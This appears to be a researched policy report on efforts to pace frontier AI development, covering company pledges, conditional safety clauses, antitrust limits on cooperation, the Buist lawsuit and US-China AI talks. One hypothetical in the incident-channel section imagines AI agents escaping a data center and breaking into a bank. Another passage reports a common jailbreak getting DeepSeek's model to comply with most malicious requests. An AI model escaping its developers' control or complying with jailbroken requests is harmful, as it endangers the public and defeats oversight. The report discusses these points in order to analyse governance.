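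The mathematician Olle Häggström considered Anthropic's 14-day offer extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85. Lifland viewed the offer more favorably, calling the wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice for a longer one.

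A delay can set Anthropic back and still do little for the world. If its nearest rival is four weeks behind, a six-week delay holds back the frontier by at most four weeks, because the rival then takes the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes the first move toward pacing, but the benefit lasts only if the follower also slows down once it has caught up.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity as one basis for common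 limits. OpenAI gives up much less by proposing joint limits than Anthropic gives up by delaying, so the proposal is weaker evidence of willingness to slow down.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although one day's trading is a poor guide for a company that had gone public only eleven days earlier. ABC News also reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a week of delay gives up about as much progress as two weeks would have a year earlier.

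Amodei's broader strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that safety is practical and its rivals copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward safety and superintelligence at the same time, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives each side some support, because only a leader can lower the shared risk by slowing down alone, but a company that races to become the leader may first have to push the frontier further above the threshold.

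### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed the fear of a last-minute race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. The charter left the details to individual agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

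The idea makes sense under the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, because if the second team drops out and helps, the leader no longer has to cut corners to stay ahead. OpenAI could also contribute its researchers and computers to the leader's safety work.

The promise is hard to apply because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. A company with large investments at stake has reason to judge its rivals untrustworthy or more than two years from success. The charter also seems to be written for a race with one clear leader. If three companies are a few months apart, OpenAI cannot easily tell which one to help, and stopping its own work would still leave the other two racing.

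OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition. The question was remote in 2018, but according to the employees' statement of July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A company that still intends to keep such a promise could name an outside panel to judge whether the condition has been met, and agree in advance with its most likely partners on what help it would give.

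### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Companies have also made some of their safety rules conditional. The table gives clauses from three frameworks, each with the date of the version that contained it.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | A rival releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires of itself | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
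| **Anthropic, October 2024** | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Reconsider adopting its own | Left open |

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, without waiting for a rival to do the same. A company can be more careful than its promises require,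 but its rivals and the public cannot rely on it to do so.

These clauses are easiest to justify for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model refuses least. If one model already answers almost anything, strict filters on another prevent few attacks and annoy the legitimate scientists they wrongly block. A careful company that kept expensive safeguards might lose customers to its careless rival, and so lose money and influence that it uses for safety.

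This argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose two companies each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 4 percent. If one company halves its risk, the total falls to about 3 percent, even if the other does nothing to reduce its own. The first company's safeguards reduce the total risk by almost as much as they would if it had no rival, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to drop them.

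Critics fear that conditional clauses could start a downward spiral, in which each company relaxes its standards because another has. OpenAI's version partly guards against this by promising to stay more protective than the other developer. If two companies both make that promise, neither can use its clause to undercut the other. But a third company that hasn't made it can set a low standard, and the others may then lower theirs to just above it. There are many developers, including some that let anyone download their models, so at least one is likely to be careless.

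Mistakes about what rivals are doing make this worse. A company can test a rival's public model, but it usually can't see how the rival protects its weights or monitors its agents. It may wrongly believe that the rival has relaxed its safeguards and relax its own in response, which gives the rival a real reason to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously helps, but OpenAI judges the evidence itself and would save money by relaxing.

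The clauses are not very convincing as a deterrent like the threat to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That threat works because a race reduces the cheater's profits. When a company weakens its own safeguards, much of the extra danger falls on the public, and a careless rival may hardly notice.

California's law requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that lowers its safeguards under a clause already in its framework can argue that it is still following the framework. Regulators could close this gap by treating any use of such a clause as an important change.

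Conditions can raise standards as well as lower them. A company could promise a 60-day wait that starts as soon as two named rivals accept the same terms and let evaluators check them. Like the windfall pledge that binds nobody until every competitor has signed, this would protect the first company from slowing down alone. Unlike the public statements of September, it would also give the rivals a definite offer to accept or refuse.

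## Competition law as a limit on cooperation

An agreement among rival AI developers to slow down together might be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, on the idea that customers do best when companies compete. It allows most safety cooperation but is strictest about the kind that would slow AI development.

### What American and European law forbid

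In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They also require proof of an agreement. A company that slows down alone doesn't break Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Several companies that independently make the same choice don't break it either.

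Deals between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, share out customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court does not ask whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

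Safety concerns do not automatically justify an agreement to restrict competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". AI companies could therefore defend a common test by arguing that it helps buyers compare products, but they would find it harder to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

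No court has decided whether an agreement to slow AI development is illegal in itself. Such an agreement resembles a limit on output, but judges often examine unfamiliar kinds of agreement before condemning them. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who sue successfully receive three times what they lost.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of its main treaty, bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", and a pact to slow AI seems to fit that description. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But even an agreement whose object is to restrict competition can be exempt if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition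 in the market.

Two European cases show the difference between legal and illegal cooperation among competitors. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the same engineers' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid or on shared software.

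An agreement among companies to slow AI development would be more likely to be allowed under European competition rules than under American ones, because preventing a disaster that threatened the public would also protect the companies' customers. The companies would still have to prove that the danger was real and that no milder measure would be enough.

### Which forms of cooperation are risky?

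The table ranks six forms of cooperation from least to most risky. Courts have not ruled on most of them for AI, so the order is inferred from the statutes and from cases in other industries.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing research** | Very low | Using a paper to signal future prices or release plans to rivals | Making the work available to everyone |
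| **Exchanging threat reports** | Low | Including customers' names, prices or release dates | Sticking to technical facts and limiting their use |
| **Joint research** | Low to moderate | Promising not to do competing research | Leaving each partner free to work alone |
| **Common tests** | Low to moderate | Writing tests that exclude a competitor | Giving outsiders a vote and a right of appeal |
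| **Agreed release conditions** | High | Fixing a common date, or requiring rivals' consent | Tying the condition to a specific danger and letting each company decide whether it has met it |
| **Agreed limits on speed** | Very high | Covering all the leading companies without government involvement | Having a law impose the limit |

Joint research can carry a serious antitrust risk. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had pooled their research and patents, which could have spread good designs faster, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to get ahead of one another. They settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that pooled their alignment research would run the same risk if they also agreed not to use a result until all of them were ready.

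Companies can break competition law by using shared tests to shut out a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. They recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. The AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face a similar claim if its tests shut out open-weight developers without a good technical reason.

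Agreements on release conditions are hard to classify under competition law because their effect on competition depends heavily on their wording. Several companies might each promise not to release a model until an outside evaluator has checked whether it can help make a biological weapon. The companies would still compete, because a careful one could pass the test early and release its model before its rivals. If they instead promised not to release any model before June, the most careful company would gain nothing from being ready in March.

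### Existing shelters

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for joint research. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

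The difference between triple and single damages can decide whether a joint research project goes ahead. Suppose that the research would save a company $10 million, and that its lawyers estimate a 1 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over $600 million in customer losses. With triple damages, the expected cost is 1 percent of $1.8 billion, or $18 million, so the company stays out. With single damages, the expected cost is $6 million, so the company joins.

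The law gives little help with a slowdown because it does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect the project's secrets. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organizations that develop standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance the different interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. This protects the organization but not the companies that take part, so even if the planned AI authority qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still owe triple damages for what they did there.

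Two other legal protections cover warnings about hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to violate it, because technical details of an attack reveal little about a company's prices or business plans. The statement explains the agencies' position but does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

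The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, as long as companies do not use them as cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. Its latest short extension lasts only until December 11, 2026. The exemption also may not cover some of the risks AI developers need to discuss. A warning that someone is trying to steal a model's weights is clearly about cybersecurity, but a warning about a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus may not be, since the attacker has not broken into or damaged any computer.

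Companies that are still unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department usually takes months, but in 2020 it promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days. That July it cleared a plan for six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. A favorable letter makes a government lawsuit unlikely, although customers can still sue.

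In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were updating the guidelines. Europe has more recent guidelines, and it automatically clears many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25 percent. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit if they all worked together.

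Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks existing legal avenues leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That seems right for threat reports, research and tests, but none of these avenues was designed for an agreement to develop a product more slowly.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

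Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for Northern California. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs' only claim is that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to hold back the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages for all paying subscribers and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

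They argue that a subscription includes a stream of improvements, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement has paid too much. For example, if a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people, those subscribers would together lose $120 million in a year and could claim three times that amount, or $360 million.

The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. It also cites the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", an alleged working group that had met regularly since July, and OpenAI's confirmation of its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

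According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies may become reluctant to ask publicly whether a safety plan is legal.

Agreement among the companies is the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to prove. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay and doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman did commit OpenAI to letting in outside evaluators, but any company may do that on its own. The July statement was a request for government help, and the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to the government since 1961. The essay itself is more awkward for the defense, because the complaint quotes its argument that coordination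 would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what a cartel offers its members.

The plaintiffs also have trouble showing harm. They concede that an agreement made in September had not yet affected any product when they sued, but argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives for what to invest in and release.

By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. The responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court has set the first case conference for December 23. No judge has ruled on the claim or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

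### A narrow waiver, or none

Amodei had anticipated this problem. He wrote in the essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not need to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but did not think companies needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

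They may both be right about different activities. Companies can exchange warnings, give evaluators access and help write tests under current law. An agreed limit on the rate of progress is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection. A Justice Department promise not to sue would not be enough, because only Congress can stop customers from suing.

Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't give companies antitrust immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies were not immune for a scheme to prop up prices, even though federal officials had known about it and tolerated it. The White House Accord is not a law, so the regular meetings its signatories promised have no immunity. The meetings are probably safe while they deal with audits and internal controls, but they would become much riskier if participants discussed release dates.

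Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Claims Journal, the proposal was in the annual defense bill by mid-September, although any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year (see also Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption limited to sharing information would mostly protect cooperation that already carries relatively little legal risk, and companies that agreed to slow down would remain exposed.

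### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal doubt can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good. A company bears the whole cost of a lawsuit but gets only part of the benefit of a safer industry, so its lawyers have reason to be more cautious than the public would like.

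It is hard to tell how much cooperation uncertainty about competition law has prevented, because meetings cancelled on legal advice leave no public record. The uncertainty has evidently not stopped low-risk cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since at least 2025, and three companies began wider talks in 2026 without a waiver. It may have done more to discourage firm agreements on the speed of AI development, though companies also have commercial reasons to avoid those.

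Opponents fear that an exemption would protect a cartel. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could also agree to release them less often, spend less on research and keep prices high. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had delayed a model for safety or for profit, because a new model can be dangerous and also threaten sales of an older one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

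The government has been just as skeptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

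In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). One wanted review letters issued promptly and pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organization could work within existing law. A third opposed an exemption and preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public.

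The experts disagreed about whether current law can take safety into account. Some trusted the rule of reason to separate genuine safety work from collusion. But one argued that the 1978 engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and that they have no expertise in doing so. This respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law. But if the respondent is right about the engineers' case, guidance could not legalize an agreed slowdown and could only warn companies against one.

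The survey collects opinions from a panel the Chamber chose and is not a poll of the profession. One of the two positions the Chamber offered combined "exemption or guidance", although many respondents wanted guidance without an exemption. The Chamber also quoted the answers without names, so readers cannot check whether any of the experts work for AI companies or their opponents.

A law limiting the pace of AI development would avoid most of this dispute, because companies would not need to agree on a limit with one another. Even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. However, a national law would not bind developers in other countries, so its effect on the race would also depend on what other governments did.

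## Cooperation and rivalry between governments

A government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so none of them has to trust the others or fear an antitrust lawsuit. But nobody can impose a limit on the government itself. When a state breaks a treaty, the other members can only complain, retaliate or leave, whereas a company whose partner breaks a contract can sue for damages. For example, the United States accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

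### Armies, chips and companies

A company that falls behind in AI loses customers, but a government may fear for its country's safety and can respond with military force. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which people played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. The companies usually sided with their own governments. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Even when the players had agreed to slow down, deception was common, and the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most frequent events.

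The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to how likely a war is. The facilitators' more useful conclusion is that good outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and undemocratic governments would keep their autonomy. A state has little reason to let anyone else win if it expects the winner to overthrow it.

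Governments can also hold their rivals back directly. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, something no American developer could do to a competitor. These export controls complicate cooperation. If they work, Washington has less need for an agreement. Beijing, meanwhile, may suspect that American safety proposals are another way to keep China behind.

### Joint tests among allies

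Friendly governments cooperate mainly on testing. In November 2024, public institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). China is not a member. The network's first three joint exercises tested models and compared the members' testing methods.

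| Exercise | Models | Subject | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, made-up answers, use of several languages | Small differences in method, or in how an institute ran the model, could change the score |
| **Early 2025** | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English |
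| **Mid-2025** | AI agents | Leaking private information, fraud, hacking | Testers need to read what an agent did at each step, as well as whether it succeeded |

Few institutes could have written and checked the questions for the second exercise on their own, because the languages included Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The members also found that they could not rely entirely on AI models to grade the answers. An answer might begin with a refusal and then give the forbidden advice anyway, or mix a warning with real help, so people often had to decide what counted as a failure.

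Small differences between languages are also hard to measure. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of 500 harmful requests in English and 87 percent of 500 in another language. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could be due to chance. The institutes would need several thousand requests in each language to be confident that a gap this small was real.

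In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the explanation that the change reflected a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. Britain became the network's coordinator after a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members later met in Seoul to continue work on a common guide to good testing.

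The new name narrows the network's purpose, which probably helps to keep in governments that dislike talk of AI safety. The members had also already achieved the most in measurement. But a shared test does not commit anyone to act on a bad result. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they exposed no secrets and could not affect a decision to release a new frontier model.

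### Early access to companies' models

Governments can test models before release only if the developers agree or a law requires it. Leading developers promised Britain early access in 2023, and the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The two governments then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them in late 2024. o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best model the institute had tested before.

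In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess early versions of their models. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the center assesses capabilities and security. Together with the earlier agreements, this gave the government some access to models from most leading American developers. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result may be able to delay or withdraw.

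Most other members of the network have no such access to the leading American models and depend on what the American and British governments or the companies tell them. Those two governments also have reasons to withhold information. A government can use a model that finds software flaws to learn which of its own systems need repair and which foreign systems it could break into. Similarly, an ally would want details of the weaknesses in internet encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, but a code-breaking agency might want few people to have them.

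A government doesn't need permission to test a model that a rival has released for download. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This was useful safety information, but the Commerce Department also presented it as proof that American AI was better and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Chinese developers can use such findings to fix flaws, but they have more reason to doubt them when the same announcement promotes their competitors.

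### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office, but he and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

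Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for Americans who doubt the value of talking to China, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

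China and the United States held the first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's Ministry of Commerce. Linking AI to trade gives both sides more to bargain with, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt work on preventing accidents.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this agreement seventh. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

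The American and Chinese statements on AI are nearly identical (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November. The two governments apparently agreed on the text without difficulty, perhaps because it requires little of them.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

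Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involved" could mean that an officer reviews the evidence and chooses the target, or that someone approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

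Rivalry continued that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The next table compares the two governments' positions by late November.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious AI incidents** | Agreed to a direct channel | Agreed to a direct channel |
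| **Rules** | Offers to exchange testing practices, opposes "robust regulation" | Wants rules that apply worldwide |
| **Where to negotiate** | Direct talks and agreements with chosen partners | Direct talks, with a central role for the United Nations |
| **Chips** | Sells nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200, and only under license | Objects to the restrictions and builds its own |
| **Distillation** | Accuses Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale | Defends it as a standard technique |

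Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for broader rules. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman stressed the United Nations' central role and promised to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In October, foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, another spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

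These requests also serve China's interests. China can find allies in the United Nations among the many countries that American chip controls and supply agreements leave out. A worldwide rule on access to technology might also weaken those controls. Trump rejected the broader approach on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. China's offer may be sincere, but China has not had to show what it would give up, because the United States has not accepted.

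### Would a warning be believed?

The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from an American data center and break into a Chinese bank, and Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the American government did it on purpose. A call from American officials describing it as an accident would be weak evidence, since they would make the same call after a deliberate attack.

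A quick warning that contained the technical details needed to shut the agents out would be more convincing, because it would ruin a deliberate attack. Suppose an innocent government would send one 80 percent of the time, and an attacker only 5 percent of the time. After receiving such a warning, Chinese officials should lower their estimate that the attack was deliberate to

0.2 × 0.05/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5 percent.

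If no warning came, they should raise it to 54 percent. An unreliable channel could therefore do harm, because each side would treat silence as a sign of hostility even if the other had not noticed the escape or had been arguing over whom to call.

The details of the channel therefore matter a lot, but as of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A developer would also have to tell its government about an escape within hours. The government might then hesitate to warn a rival if the warning would reveal how capable the escaped model was or how poorly the developer had protected it.

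### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

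Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. They show Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on American models' output. This could weaken the chip controls, because a developer that trains on a rival's output may need less computing power to reach the same level.

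At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, the United States could regain a long lead by stopping it and might feel less need to negotiate on safety. If it is a minor one, Chinese developers will stay close behind anyway, and a safety agreement with them is worth more.

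Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The two practices are not equivalent, because the Chinese developers chose to release those models for others to use. But both practices show that the two industries are less separate than their governments' statements suggest.

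The dispute makes joint testing harder because a tester could also use a model's answers to distill it. The United States is therefore unlikely to give a Chinese institute extensive access to an unreleased American model. The two governments could still exchange testing methods, and each could test the models made by its own country's developers.

### Appeals from other governments

Countries without a leading AI developer would also suffer from a disaster, and they have asked for a say. Stan reported that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22, 2026. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

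On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will seek support for the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

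The G20 is a sensible place to try, since it includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call in November. But the three proposals compete with one another and with the direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Governments that agree on the need for rules can still waste a year deciding which organization should write them, because each prefers the one where it has the most influence.

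The countries making these appeals have some power of their own. The European Union can keep a dangerous model off a large market, and the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need. If these countries used such powers in a declaration, for example by promising to buy AI only from developers that accept outside tests, they would put more pressure on the two leading countries than by asking them again to cooperate.

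### Which research can rivals share?

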